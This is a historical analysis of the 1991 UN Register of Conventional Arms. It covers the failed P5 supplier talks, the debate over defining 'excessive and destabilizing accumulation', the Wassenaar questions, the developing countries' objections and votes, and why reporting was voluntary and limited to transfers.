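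China's foreign ministry summoned the American ambassador and told him that China "would find it difficult to stay" in the talks if the sale went ahead. A vice-minister called the sale gross interference in China's internal affairs. Under the London guidelines, the five were to avoid sales that interfered in the internal affairs of sovereign states, but there was no procedure for deciding whether a sale did so. Washington could answer that the aircraft were for defence, which the guidelines allowed.

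Two weeks later China also boycotted the separate Middle East talks in Moscow, The Independent reported. Lewis says the suppliers' talks collapsed when China withdrew. Lara Lumpe of the Federation of American Scientists was more hopeful at the end of the year, and urged the incoming Clinton administration in an open letter to rescue the "sputtering" talks (Lumpe, 1992). The five did not resume them.

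China had the most obvious grievance, but Britain was also thinking about Taiwan as a customer. In February 1992, four months after Britain hosted the meeting that agreed the guidelines, a British diplomat warned his superiors that Britain was falling behind other European Community countries in exporting military equipment to Taiwan (Morris, *Taiwan*, 1992).

### Was the Register a fallback?

In an article for the Arms Control Association, Laurance described the Register as "the fallback position for a failed P5 effort", meaning the talks among the Security Council's five permanent members. He also suggested that the Register may have contributed significantly to the talks' failure. Governments may have chosen the Register because they could not agree on controls, but having it may also have made controls easier to abandon.

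The dates do not fit very well with the account of the Register as a fallback after arms control talks failed. Major proposed a register seven weeks before Bush announced his plan and three months before the permanent five first met. The talks had not yet failed when the Assembly founded the Register in December 1991, nine months before the quarrel over Taiwan. Governments may still have chosen it because they expected controls to fail, as Laurance and colleagues' account of the mood in the spring of 1991 suggests.

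There is some evidence that the Register drew support away from controls. In a 1993 article, reprinted in part by Laurance and colleagues, Laurance wrote that arms importers had long suspected a northern conspiracy to deny them weapons, and found a register "a safer response" to Iraq. Exporters facing protests from their own arms industries also took comfort in it. He expected many states to submit reports, partly because a failed register might bring back more extreme proposals. Lewis noticed a similar effect in the later talks on a wider export regime, where countries were unwilling to accept rules on arms that differed from those they had agreed at the UN.

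None of this shows that a government gave up a control it would otherwise have accepted. France and China objected to advance notice itself, and probably would have done so without a register. The United States pushed hardest for advance notice, but it does not seem to have wanted the Register as an easier substitute, since it was slow to support the Register and joined the co-sponsors only when the resolution was clearly going to pass.

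More plausibly, the Register made the lack of controls easier to defend. When a member of Parliament asked Major what had come of the European declaration on arms exports, he began his answer with the resolution on the register, which had just passed the First Committee by a large majority (Hansard, 27 November 1991).

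## What does "excessive and destabilizing accumulation" mean?

The resolution that Major cited, the UN General Assembly's *Transparency in Armaments* (1991), committed the Assembly to preventing a kind of arms build-up that it did not define. Its preamble called "excessive and destabilizing arms build-ups" a threat to peace, and its second numbered paragraph declared member states' "determination to prevent the excessive and destabilizing accumulation of arms, including conventional arms".

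The Assembly used both "build-up" and "accumulation" without distinguishing them, though their meanings differ slightly. A build-up is a process, while an accumulation can also be the resulting stock. A country that keeps 5,000 tanks and buys no more for ten years has an accumulation but no build-up.

In the third paragraph, member states reaffirmed the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and added that they "also have the right to acquire arms with which to defend themselves". They had already promised to take account of "legitimate security needs", and of the principle that all states should keep their security undiminished at the lowest possible level of armaments. Read together, these paragraphs allow a state the weapons it needs for its defence and treat any others as objectionable. But they contain no number, ratio or procedure for telling the two apart. In paragraph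 12 the Assembly passed the question to the Conference on Disarmament.

The Assembly chose the wording "excessive and destabilizing", so an accumulation must be both. In their 1991 study, the United Nations experts had urged governments to avoid "excessive or destabilising" build-ups, which would include those with only one of the two faults, but a few paragraphs later they hoped a register would reveal those that were "manifestly excessive and destabilizing".

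### Testing the two conditions

An arsenal can be called excessive only by comparison with what its owner legitimately needs for defence. According to Zaleski's *Transparency in Armaments* (2011), the Netherlands and Japan recalled the Gulf War when they argued for the draft resolution in November 1991. They said that no state should seek a level of arms that no longer bore any relationship to its needs for self-defence. That standard would cover only extreme cases. In other cases, what a state needs depends on who might attack, with what forces, and how much its allies would help. Governments usually keep such estimates secret and have good reason to make them generous. A country's needs also change whenever its neighbours buy weapons.

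Calling an accumulation of arms "destabilizing" requires predicting its effects. Neighbouring states might arm themselves in response, or an attack might become more likely, either because the state acquiring the arms can now win a war or because a frightened neighbour decides to strike first. One effect can occur without the other, since neighbours who arm in response may make an attack less likely. An accumulation can also have these effects without being excessive. The experts noted that a state trying to meet what it sees as its own security requirements can cause others in the region to buy more arms.

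A small country beside a large and hostile one might train most of its adults as reservists and fill its border region with artillery. It would have many guns per inhabitant, but it could hardly invade anyone because it would lack the transport and aircraft to take them far. Its force might be larger than it needs, but it would not be very destabilizing. Judged only by the number of weapons, it would seem more worrying than several countries that are more dangerous.

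A small purchase can be much more alarming than a large one. Suppose a government buys 24 long-range strike aircraft in a region where nobody else has any. It may have a sound defensive reason, and 24 is not many. But its neighbours could now lose their own air forces on the ground in the first hours of a war, so in a crisis they might attack first. Even air-defence missiles can have this effect if they protect an advancing army. On a strict reading, the Assembly's phrase would not cover the aircraft purchase, because it is destabilizing but not excessive.

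Excess is also hard to judge when two rivals arm in step. If each goes from 1,000 tanks to 3,000 over ten years, each can truthfully say that it only matched the other. Neither has gained a better chance of winning, so neither arsenal looks excessive on its own. Yet both countries might have been just as safe with 1,000. Judged together, they fall short of the principle of the lowest possible level of armaments, but neither could follow it alone without falling behind.

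Iraq easily met both conditions by August 1990. The judgement would have been harder in 1988, when Iraq had just finished a war with the much more populous Iran and its creditors in the Gulf still wanted it to be strong. Kuwait found Iraq's tanks reassuring then, and most of them were still in service when Iraq invaded Kuwait.

### Correcting false fears and exposing real build-ups

The experts argued that a register would correct false fears and give early warning of real dangers. These two purposes require different information and different responses.

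A government might plan to order 300 tanks to keep up with a rival that it believes has bought 400, when the rival has bought only 100. If the government learns the true figure and believes it, it can cancel the order. For the figure to be believed, the rival has to report its purchases in convincing detail, and the seller's figures should match. The United Nations experts wrote that simple measures might be enough to inform the public, but that building confidence was "more exacting". The two governments could then discuss why they are buying weapons, and the experts thought informal regional talks would be especially valuable. Nobody has to decide what is excessive for this to work. A report that arrives a year late can still be useful, because such suspicions often last for years.

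Accurate figures will not reassure a government whose fears are justified. They might still warn it, but the most useful information for that purpose is what weapons a state already has and what it has on order. The buyer has a motive to withhold this information, but its suppliers can report in its place. Saudi Arabia submitted no return for 1992, so Laurance and colleagues reconstructed its imports from its suppliers' returns.

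A warning also has to arrive in time. The experts said governments could report a deal when they signed the contract, when delivery began or ended, or when the weapons were ready for use. The Assembly chose annual reports on deliveries, due by 30 April of the following year. A tank that arrived in January 1992 therefore did not have to be reported until the end of April 1993, and the UN published the first returns only that autumn. Laurance wrote for the Arms Control Association that a build-up normally takes years to look dangerous. The delay might therefore not matter much for an arsenal like Iraq's, which grew over a decade, though it could make a warning about a small but decisive purchase useless.

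The G7 leaders expected a register to "alert the international community" when a state tried to build up its holdings beyond a reasonable level. Someone would then have to decide what was reasonable, and either persuade suppliers to stop selling or help the state's neighbours defend themselves. A warning therefore depends on the missing definition of an excessive accumulation, although reassurance does not.

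The two purposes can also conflict. A government may share figures to reassure its neighbours, but it has less reason to do so if others might use them to cut off its supplies. This worry soon came up in Geneva. The United Nations disarmament yearbook for 1992 lists, among the points delegations raised, a demand that the information states supplied not be linked to decisions on economic and technological assistance. They had grounds for concern, since the G7 leaders had welcomed moves by several donors to consider disproportionate military spending when planning aid.

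### Would a register have helped against Iraq?

A register could have helped by giving governments new information about Iraq or by getting them to act on what they already knew.

It would probably have told them little, because researchers had already published estimates of Iraq's large deliveries and the selling governments had approved most of the sales themselves. The first returns, for 1992, give some idea of what official reports might have added. Laurance and colleagues found that these returns revealed some unknown deals, mainly in weapons for land warfare, such as Chinese artillery for Iran and Romanian armour and artillery for Moldova. But Ian Anthony wrote in his preface to their report that the Register's information about the arms trade was probably the least interesting thing about it, because it confirmed what was already known. In Iraq's case, official reports would most likely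 have provided a better count of artillery and armoured vehicles.

The last returns before the invasion, covering 1989, might even have been reassuring, because Iraq's imports had fallen so far by then. To see the danger, a reader would have had to add up many years of returns and estimate how many weapons Iraq had lost in the war with Iran.

Most of Iraq's weapons came from permanent members of the Security Council, which did not need a register to learn about their own sales.

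Supporters of a register can reply that official figures are harder to dismiss than estimates by outsiders. Adam Daniel Rotfeld, the director of SIPRI, argued in his foreword to the report by Laurance and colleagues that without agreed official data, a government can stall a discussion by questioning the numbers. The British government withheld figures on its sales to Iraq even after the invasion. If it had been filing a return every year, members of Parliament could have asked about the numbers in it, and the government could not have claimed that they were wrong or confidential. Britain's heaviest exports might have been too few to provoke much debate, but France would have had to list its Mirages and Exocets.

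The United Nations experts also thought that publicity might restrain sellers. They reported that it was widely assumed governments would drop some sales if they expected the public to object, and suggested that even delayed publicity might affect a deal. But in Britain, press reports about arms sales to Iraq helped to change government policy only after the war over Kuwait. While politicians still saw Iraq as a counterweight to Iran, publicity might not have turned them against the sales. India raised a similar doubt when the Conference on Disarmament (1993) discussed whether the Register would restrain suppliers, saying that much would depend on the image of the particular sale, the nature of the government and its relationship with an informed public. For most of the 1980s, the Soviet Union and China, two of Iraq's main suppliers, faced little such pressure from their own publics.

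A register might have done more if it had come with a forum where governments could question each other. Kuwait or Israel could then have asked the suppliers, each used to considering only its own deliveries, to look at them together. The G7 leaders had urged a procedure for seeking clarification, and the experts had mentioned a consultative commission as a longer-term possibility, though mainly to resolve discrepancies between reports. The Assembly created neither. Laurance wrote in his article for the Arms Control Association that states never seriously considered the consultative mechanism some had hoped for.

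If the Register had existed in the 1980s, it could have embarrassed some Western suppliers and perhaps lost Iraq a few contracts, but it probably would not have prevented the build-up. Iraq had several sellers to choose from, and the largest was the least exposed to public criticism.

### The attempt at a definition in Geneva

Governments began trying to clarify the phrase within months. The United Nations yearbook for 1992 records that in May the UN Disarmament Commission agreed on guidelines that referred to "destabilizing accumulations of arms inconsistent with legitimate security needs". This wording combined the two conditions but left open which needs were legitimate.

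The Conference on Disarmament, which had the formal task, started slowly. Some members of the Group of 21, a caucus of mostly non-aligned countries, at first opposed putting transparency on the agenda. The Conference added it on 26 May and held five informal meetings in June. According to Zaleski, who had served as the Conference's secretary, delegations used these meetings to name the issues that interested them without discussing them in substance. In 1993 the Conference set up a committee, which debated them more fully.

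India pointed out that paragraph 12 of the resolution left open who should decide what was excessive and destabilizing. Every possible judge had a bias, since few governments would condemn their own arsenals, their neighbours would be quick to see a threat, and the permanent members of the Security Council were the main arms sellers. Argentina and Italy doubted that a common limit was possible, because countries' ideas of what was excessive reflected different regional, cultural and historical experiences.

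Other delegations tried to find something to measure. The report of the Conference on Disarmament records these proposals:

- Nigeria suggested the ratio of offensive to defensive weapons, or the military's share of the national budget.
- Sweden suggested the yearly growth of military spending, and spending compared with a country's economic strength.
- China suggested military spending as a share of national income, per inhabitant, per soldier and per unit of territory, along with the number of soldiers per unit of territory.

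Military spending as a share of national income shows how heavy the burden is, not how dangerous the army is. Iraq's wartime spending would have scored high on some of these measures, but a poor country under attack may spend just as large a share, and a rich one can build a powerful force with a small part of its income. Several of China's indices would have favored China. Dividing by territory and population makes a very large country look lightly armed and a city-state such as Singapore look heavily armed. Spending per soldier makes rich countries with advanced equipment look worst. Nigeria's ratio would require agreement on which weapons are offensive, but a tank can be used for attack or defense.

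France and the United States doubted that such indices would give the desired result. The United States preferred to look at the weapons that countries held and made for themselves. The United States and Argentina recommended the London guidelines on arms exports as a starting point. Russia suggested drawing on agreements such as the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Italy hoped governments could work toward a definition gradually, partly by studying the returns to the Register.

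The members also disagreed about whether they needed a definition before doing anything else. Australia, France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States thought the committee might be unable to agree on one for the time being but could still develop practical ways to share information. Hungary did not wait for an exact threshold and wanted openness to expose unacceptable accumulations early enough for other countries to react. Eleven countries, including India, Egypt, Iran, Mexico and Pakistan, replied that the committee could not make real progress without a common understanding of its terms.

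Governments can exchange figures, and even be reassured by them, without agreeing on a limit. But before revealing its whole arsenal, a country might reasonably want to know what others would consider excessive. Demanding a definition was also a convenient way to put off disclosure. China and India both declined to support an exchange of data on holdings and national production, and called for more study of the criteria for excessive accumulation.

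The committee could not even agree on which weapons it was discussing. Egypt held that weapons of mass destruction were inherently excessive and destabilizing. The resolution gave this view some support, since its phrase "arms, including conventional arms" implies that other kinds counted too. Most of the Group of 21 wanted the Register to cover nuclear weapons. Western and Eastern European countries objected that listing weapons of mass destruction in a register of transfers would imply that such transfers were acceptable. They also pointed to the dangers of massive conventional arsenals.

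These positions hardened during the 1994 session. Zaleski concludes that members had "totally different understandings" of the phrase. The Group of 21 saw the main threat in weapons that the nuclear powers already possessed, while the Western and Eastern European countries saw it in conventional arms beyond a state's legitimate needs, as in Iraq's case. The Group of 21 would support the committee only if it covered weapons of mass destruction, and the Conference did not re-establish it in 1995. The decision on the committee had also become tied to decisions on two others, on outer space and on assurances to states without nuclear weapons.

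Hendrik Wagenmakers, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the UN's technical panel on the Register, told the First Committee in 1993 that there had been a consensus after the Gulf War against excessive and destabilizing accumulations, according to a UN summary record. In a later article for the Acronym Institute, he complained about the "totally inadequate reception" the Conference had given the Assembly's request. The consensus he described may have depended on leaving the phrase undefined, because each government could then assume it referred to other countries' weapons.

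### The Wassenaar questions

A group of exporting countries later took a more practical approach. The Wassenaar Arrangement, formed in 1995, is a group of states that coordinate their controls on exports of conventional arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members aim to prevent destabilizing accumulations, and in December 1998 they approved a list of questions to help them recognise one. They amended it in 2004 and 2011. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) groups the questions under six headings, shortened here:

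- **Motives.** What is the state's military doctrine? Does it want the weapons for self-defence, for prestige, for a strategic advantage or to copy them? Is there a clear risk that it will attack another country or enforce a territorial claim?
- **The region.** Do its countries have territorial, economic, ethnic or religious disputes? Does the accumulation exceed legitimate defence needs, or is it a proportionate response to a threat? Would neighbours buy similar weapons, or feel that they had to use force first in a crisis?
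- **Political and economic standing.** Does the state comply with arms control agreements and take part in the UN Register? How much of its gross domestic product does it spend on the military, and can its economy bear the cost?
- **Operational capability.** Would the purchase replace old equipment or bring a new capability to the region? Can other countries counter it? Does the state have enough trained people to use it?
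- **Technology.** Would the state gain a substantial technological advantage, or become able to make the weapon itself?
- **Other factors.** Could the weapons endanger the exporter's own forces or its allies? Might they reach terrorists or the illicit market?

Members added the question about terrorists in 2004. The list's title refers only to "potentially destabilising accumulations", and whether an accumulation is excessive has become one consideration among many. The questions also cover weapons that a state makes for itself, and they deal better with difficult cases than a simple count would. For example, an exporter that considers whether a purchase would bring a new capability to a region can recognise a small but decisive purchase. But the questions can lead to conflicting conclusions when two rivals arm in step, because each purchase may be a proportionate response even though the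 purchases together may amount to an arms race.

The members describe the list as non-binding and unfinished. They set no threshold and did not rank the questions by priority, and each country still decides on its own export licences. Laurance notes in his Arms Control Association article that, unlike the Register's founders, the members also created a forum where states can raise questions about dangerous build-ups. However, the discussions are private and importers do not take part.

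Much of this list would have counted against Iraq well before August 1990. Iraq had invaded Iran, had a border dispute with Kuwait and was spending more on its forces than it could afford. France and Britain later had to fight an army they had helped to equip. But a government that wanted to keep selling could have argued that Iraq's purchases were a proportionate response to Iran, and many governments in the 1980s would have agreed.

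## Who objected to the draft resolution, and what did they win?

In autumn 1991, governments in the First Committee argued more about which weapons states should report than about what "excessive and destabilizing" meant. Several developing countries objected that a record of imports and exports would reveal the weapons countries bought abroad, but not those that countries with large arms industries made for themselves. The standard return left out national production and stockpiles, but the objectors won an invitation for states to report both, a 1994 review of the Register's scope, and a request that the Conference on Disarmament take up military technology and weapons of mass destruction.

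### The draft and its sponsors

The European Community and Japan had proposed a narrower plan, which Laurance and colleagues describe as a "Register of International Arms Transfers". They write that the text went beyond trade only after "stiff resistance from some key developing states". Pablo Emilio Sader of Uruguay, who reported to the Assembly on the committee's work, said delegations had negotiated and debated this subject more intensively than any other that session, according to the UN General Assembly's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the 65th Meeting* (1991).

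The sponsors issued a revised draft on 13 November. The United Nations entry lists 28 sponsors, including Japan, Canada, the Soviet Union, five of its former Warsaw Pact allies, and all twelve members of the European Community. Bolivia and Venezuela were the only Latin American sponsors. No African or Arab country was on the list, and the United States had not yet joined it.

Colombia, which had started the effort in 1988, was also missing. It sponsored a separate draft on international arms transfers with fourteen other countries, including India, Australia and Peru, according to the United Nations entry for that draft. The committee adopted it without a vote on 15 November. Sader noted that it was the first draft under this agenda item to ask the Secretary-General to make available what states told him about illicit arms transfers. Colombia had originally worried about weapons reaching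 the drug trade. The Register would not cover these because it records only transfers that governments make.

### The amendments of 14 November

The day after the revised draft appeared, one country, almost certainly Egypt, proposed amendments that would have rewritten the draft's central paragraphs. The sponsor's name is garbled in the UN General Assembly's digitised copy, but Egypt pressed similar demands for years afterwards. The Egyptian government evidently still wanted changes, even though one of its ambassadors, Abdel Halim Badawi, had been among the eighteen UN experts who unanimously recommended a register of arms transfers in July.

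The amendments would have made five main changes:

- The Register would include production, stockpiles, delivery systems and transfers of armaments technology, as well as transfers of weapons.
- A panel of governmental experts, chosen with regard to geographical balance, would work out all the procedures, taking account of states' security interests and regional factors.
- States would report only in accordance with whatever the Assembly decided about the panel's findings in autumn 1992.
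- The Secretary-General and the panel would recommend ways to bring in weapons of mass destruction, and also new weapons still under research and development, by the Assembly's session in 1993.
- Paragraphs 12 to 15 of the draft would disappear.

Egypt's text described the register as "comprehensive, universal, non-discriminatory and voluntary", so the two sides already agreed that no state would have to take part.

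The third change mattered almost as much as the first. The sponsors wanted the Assembly to decide the Register's basic contents immediately, while memories of the war were fresh. Under the amendments, governments would have created the Register in 1991 but decided its contents a year later, giving the objectors a second chance to add production and stockpiles.

The deletions probably had a similar purpose. Paragraph 12 of the adopted resolution refers disputed questions to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where a single member could hold them up. If the numbering had not changed since the revised draft, Egypt wanted to keep those questions at the UN in New York, where every state had a vote.

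### The committee vote

The amendments never came to a vote. The UN General Assembly's *Reports of the First Committee on Agenda Items 47 to 68* (1991) lists them with the note "no action taken". Instead, the Dutch delegation orally announced changes to the draft on 15 November, just before the committee voted on it. Pakistan later acknowledged that the sponsors had "partially" accommodated some of its concerns.

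Cuba requested a recorded vote and voted against the draft. North Korea and Singapore abstained, and the committee adopted the draft by a large majority. Singapore complained afterwards that the late changes had left it no time to consult its government. Syria had not had time to study the changes but voted in favour, hoping they would meet some of its concerns.

The sponsors won Syria's vote on 15 November, but because of their haste they lost it once Syrian officials had read the new wording.

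### The discrimination argument

The fullest statement of the objectors' case came from the Cuban delegate, Mujica Cantelar, just before the Assembly's final vote on 9 December. It appears in the UN General Assembly's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the 66th Meeting* (1991). His argument runs as follows:

1. A country without an arms industry imports nearly all its major weapons. If it reports its imports in full, other governments learn about nearly everything it adds to its forces.
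2. A country with a large arms industry supplies its own forces mainly from its own factories. Its return shows what it sells abroad, which Cuba put at only 5 to 15 per cent of output for the main producers, "particularly the United States".
3. A rule that reveals much more about some states than about others is discriminatory, even if it asks all of them for the same figures.

Cuba concluded that the Register would contradict its own claim to be universal and non-discriminatory, and that this would discourage states from joining.

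By Cuba's figures, a country that built 1,000 tanks in a year would report exporting 50 to 150, but could put the other 850 to 950 into service without reporting them. A country that bought 60 tanks abroad would report all 60.

Importers had made the same complaint about the draft convention of 1925, and its first two steps are largely correct. But Cuba overstated the burden on importers when it said that countries without an arms industry "would be required to reveal all of their stocks". Reporting was voluntary, and tanks that Syria had bought in the 1980s would never appear in a return for a later year.

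Voluntary reporting protects importers less than it protects producers. If an importer doesn't report, its suppliers can still report what they sold to it, as Saudi Arabia's did in the first year. A government that buys from its own factories has no foreign supplier who could report the purchase.

The imbalance matters most between rivals. If two neighbours both import their weapons, each learns about as much as it reveals, but if one makes its own, the other gives up information and gets little back. Syria faced Israel, which built its own tanks and artillery, and Cuba faced the United States. Pakistan faced India, which had a much larger arms industry. Pakistan had raised the same issue before 1991, when it got production included in Japan's draft of 1976.

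Cuba also argued that because states cannot transfer weapons that nobody has produced, a register of production was "a fundamental necessity". This argument is weaker. Production figures are needed to compare countries' military strength, but a customs service can record trade by counting the tanks that cross a border, without knowing how many the factory made.

### Weapons of mass destruction and technology

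Syria told the Assembly that justice required the resolution to cover all weapons of mass destruction, as well as the production and stockpiling of conventional arms. Algeria wanted the Register extended to weapons "with more devastating effects". Neither named a country, but the First Committee was considering a resolution on Israeli nuclear armament at the same session.

This objection would hold even if every state reported every tank it bought or built. A country without nuclear weapons would be disclosing the main part of its military strength, while a nuclear-armed rival would still be keeping its most powerful weapons secret.

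A register of transfers was poorly suited to correcting that. Governments hardly ever transfer nuclear weapons to each other, so a column for them on the form would have stayed empty. To be useful to Syria, the Register would have had to list nuclear stockpiles, which was a much larger demand.

The demand to cover technology fitted the Register better. A country that buys a production line for artillery can equip its army from home without showing any import of guns. Iraq, for example, had bought machine tools for its munitions factories. Cuba, Pakistan, Algeria and Uganda all wanted technology included, but none of them explained to the Assembly how states would count a set of drawings or a team of advisers, which can't be tallied in units as tanks can.

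### The sponsors' reply

The sponsors answered the objectors in the resolution's preamble. The text adopted by the UN General Assembly presents the Register "as a first step", to include data on transfers and "other interrelated information". With this wording, the sponsors admitted that the first version would be incomplete and asked the objectors to accept it anyway.

Ian Anthony of SIPRI, writing later and from outside government, put the case most bluntly. In his preface to the report by Laurance and colleagues, he wrote that critics were choosing between a limited, voluntary register and "no register at all". He thought governments might need several years to satisfy themselves that the first version had done no harm.

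Hendrik Wagenmakers, the Dutch ambassador, gave a more technical defence. He wrote in 1993 that the seven categories covered weapons needed for surprise attacks and large-scale operations, and that such weapons were "relatively easy to identify, define, record and monitor". That is a good reason to count tanks before rifles, but it does not explain why states should report imported tanks and leave out domestically made ones. Domestically made tanks are just as easy to identify, and the state that owns them knows exactly how many it ordered.

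We therefore have to rely mostly on Anthony's argument, which rests on a judgement about what governments would have refused. That judgement is hard to dispute for nuclear stockpiles and weapons still in development, but less certain for tanks and aircraft. Many of the sponsors had signed the European treaty of 1990 and were already exchanging figures for those weapons. However, they had agreed to do so in return for the same information from their neighbours, and nobody had offered them a worldwide exchange on those terms.

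There is also some reason to doubt that all the objectors really wanted a fuller register. A government that dislikes disclosure can avoid openly opposing transparency by demanding a comprehensive system that it knows the nuclear powers will reject. Egypt, Iran and Pakistan were among the countries that later insisted in Geneva on settling definitions first. But the discrimination argument does not depend on the motives of the governments that made it.

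### The final vote in the Assembly

The Assembly was due to vote on 6 December, but its budget committee had not finished working out what the Register would cost, so the vote moved to 9 December.

The Cuban delegate told the UN General Assembly that, since the committee vote, several of the resolution's sponsors had approached his government, together and separately, to ask it to change its vote. He said that Cuba did not oppose a register in principle, only a "partial and selective" one. He blamed the "intransigent position of some countries" for the failure to reach a consensus, but announced that Cuba would abstain, hoping that the sponsors would be more flexible the following year.

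A single opposing vote could not have endangered the resolution, but the sponsors probably cared about it because a voluntary register depends on willing participants. A state that had voted against the register would have an obvious reason to ignore it.

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 150 votes to none, with Cuba and Iraq abstaining. Iraq, whose purchases had prompted the vote, did not explain its abstention at the meeting. According to the United Nations voting record, fourteen of the 166 members did not vote, among them China, Syria, and Djibouti, which had cast the only vote against the study in 1988. Not all of them were objecting, since El Salvador and Sudan said afterwards that they had meant to vote in favour.

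In 1988 the United States, India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had abstained in the vote to commission a study. All five now voted for the Register itself. The concessions may have helped win over Egypt and India, but the war had also changed the situation, most obviously for Kuwait.

After the vote, eight countries explained their positions. Six had reservations despite voting in favour:

- **Pakistan** said the text still fell short. It described the register it would have preferred in almost the same words as the amendments of 14 November. It also traced arms build-ups to territorial disputes, foreign occupation and ambitions for regional hegemony, and argued that transparency would succeed only if states settled those conflicts.
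- **Algeria** wanted the Register extended as soon as possible to all types of weapons, production capacity, stockpiles and technology.
- **Iran** regretted that the sponsors had missed the chance to create the UN's first comprehensive system of reporting on armaments.
- **North Korea** had abstained in committee because it found the draft "one-sided" against countries that receive arms. It now voted yes, hoping that the Register would encourage restrictions on nuclear transfers.
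- **Singapore** also moved from abstention to support, but said the resolution would have enjoyed stronger backing if it had considered states' national security interests.
- **Uganda** expected the experts to correct the imbalance between transfers and the areas left out. It also asked that nobody use the Register to interfere with legitimate defence or to set conditions for development aid.

Syria took no part in the vote. It explained that the oral amendments did not meet its minimum requirements and that the Register did "an injustice to countries that do not produce arms".

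Lithuania, which had just regained its independence, did not object to the Register but doubted that it could complete the form. Under the draft's annex, states were to report weapons imported into or exported from their territory. Soviet troops were still in Lithuania without its consent, and Moscow did not tell the Lithuanian government what equipment they moved in or out. In 1992 the expert panel required that title and control change hands, so such equipment did not count as a Lithuanian import.

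### China's position

China gave no explanation at the meeting on 9 December. The other objectors' main complaint was that they wanted the Register to cover holdings and national production. China was later reluctant in Geneva to exchange data on either, which suggests that it did not share this complaint.

That stance would fit a government that wanted less disclosure, or at least wanted to know how others would use the figures before supplying its own. China may also have disliked publicity for exports such as its sales to Iran and Iraq. Neither explanation is certain, because China's 1993 position on holdings does not establish why it withheld its vote on a register of transfers in 1991.

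### What the objectors won

Laurance and colleagues credit developing countries' resistance for the resolution's language on holdings, production, technology and weapons of mass destruction. They do not distinguish between what the sponsors conceded in the revised draft and what the Dutch delegation added on the day. The table compares the main demands with the corresponding parts of the adopted resolution.

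| Demand | Countries that made it | What the resolution contained |
|---|---|---|
| Report stockpiles and national production | Egypt, Cuba, Pakistan, Syria, Algeria, Uganda | An invitation to supply background information on both, study by the Conference on Disarmament and a review in 1994 |
| Include weapons of mass destruction | Egypt, Cuba, Syria, Algeria | A request to the Conference on Disarmament to address the subject |
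| Include transfers of military technology | Egypt, Cuba, Pakistan, Algeria, Uganda | A similar request to the Conference |
| Include delivery systems | Egypt, Pakistan | Categories for combat aircraft, and for missiles and their launchers |
| Let experts settle the contents first | Egypt, Cuba | A panel that could adjust the seven categories, which the Assembly had already listed |
| Respect states' security interests | Egypt, Singapore, Uganda | Recognition of the right to self-defence and to acquire arms for it |
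| Keep the Register separate from development aid | Uganda | No such guarantee |

The aircraft and missile categories may not have been concessions, since the sponsors had their own reasons for counting such weapons. The Register's name also changed to something closer to what the objectors wanted. The European and Japanese proposals were for a register of "arms transfers", but the Assembly created one of "conventional arms", a title that could also cover weapons that never cross a border.

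The objectors mainly won an agreement to discuss their demands later. The sponsors kept the parts that took effect immediately, namely the seven categories, the standard form for imports and exports, and a start on 1 January 1992. After voting for the resolution, the objectors could no longer hold up the Register to get it expanded, though they could still decline to report to it.

Many importers declined to report in the first year. Laurance and colleagues estimate that the exporters that submitted returns for 1992 accounted for 98 per cent of the value of major arms exports, but the importers that did so accounted for only about 65 per cent of imports. In the Middle East, only Egypt, Israel and Libya reported. North Korea, which had changed its vote to yes, did not report.

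The pattern fits Cuba's argument, but it does not prove that importers stayed away because they resented the Register's scope. Many of these governments had never published such figures, and some may not have been ready to start. Egypt reported even though it objected to the scope.

Egypt kept up the objection for years. In November 1997 the First Committee voted 81 to 45, with 16 abstentions, to approve an Egyptian draft linking transparency in conventional weapons with transparency in weapons of mass destruction and related technology (United Nations, 1997). Two years later, several Middle Eastern delegations abstained on that session's resolution on transparency in armaments because the Register still had no category for weapons of mass destruction (United Nations, 1999).

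## Why was the Register voluntary, and why did it count transfers but not stockpiles?

States that disliked the Register's scope did not have to report to it. The Assembly made reporting optional through its choice of verbs in the resolution. The word "voluntary" does not appear in the text, which Laurance and colleagues reprint in full.

### The wording of the resolution

| Paragraph | Verb | Addressed to | Content |
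|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | "Calls upon" | All member states | Exercise restraint in importing and exporting arms |
| 7 | "Requests" | The Secretary-General | Set up and maintain the Register |
| 8 | "Requests" | The Secretary-General, helped by a panel | Work out the procedures and report on how to expand the Register |
| 9 | "Calls upon" | All member states | Report imports and exports every year |
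| 10 | "Invites" | Member states | Add information on holdings, national production and policies |
| 11 | "Decides" | The Assembly itself | Keep scope and participation under review |
| 12 and 13 | "Requests" | The Conference on Disarmament | Take up the disputed questions |

The Assembly can give the Secretary-General tasks, so a request to him is in practice an instruction, while a call upon member states is only a recommendation. In paragraph 5 the Assembly used the same verb to ask governments for "due restraint" in the arms trade, which was clearly not a legal duty.

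An invitation is even weaker than a request. Paragraph 10 covers only "available" information, so a government that has never compiled a list of its tanks does not have to compile one. The annex likewise says that states are "requested" to report transfers and "invited" to add background information. Every year the Secretary-General publishes the transfer figures but only an index of the background information.

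The word "voluntary" appeared instead in the objectors' amendments, which the UN General Assembly circulated on 14 November. The amendments would also have changed "calls upon" to "invites" in paragraph 9. The objectors wanted states to report far more than the sponsors proposed, but they worded the request more weakly.

### What a treaty would have cost

In their 1991 study, the United Nations experts distinguished three kinds of commitment: a voluntary arrangement that a state could leave at any time, a political commitment and a legal one. They suggested starting with a voluntary register, which would need "neither an agreement nor a formal commitment". Their model was the UN's system for reporting military spending. Only about 40 states had joined it, a discouraging precedent for a register meant to be universal. But the experts expected some problems to appear only once the register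 was running, and governments can correct a form more easily than they can amend a treaty.

A treaty would have had little existing law to build on. Ronzitti, in *Transparency and Control of Conventional Arms Transfers*, notes that international law did not oblige states to account publicly for the arms they supplied. He also cites a 1986 judgment in which the International Court of Justice held that no rules limit a state's armaments except those it has accepted. Each government would have had to give up some of that freedom and then get the treaty ratified at home.

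The 1925 convention failed because too few states ratified it, according to Ronzitti. The Register's sponsors avoided this problem because the Register needed no ratification. It took effect on 1 January 1992, 23 days after the vote, whereas the European treaty of November 1990 came into operation only in July 1992.

Many governments could not have met a binding obligation straight away. Chalmers and Greene (1994) found that even states with well-developed export controls typically had no system for counting the major weapons that crossed their borders each year. An export licence does not show how many weapons the company actually shipped, or when. Other governments had laws against disclosing such information, or contracts that promised confidentiality. Laurance reported in 1993 that Russia planned to ask its customers for permission before publishing its sales to them.

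Voluntary reporting suited the objectors, who could vote for the Register and decide later whether to report. The sponsors also gave up less than it might seem, because exporters' reports would reveal much of what reluctant importers had bought. The United Nations experts were less confident about this because they thought most suppliers would give details only with the buyer's consent.

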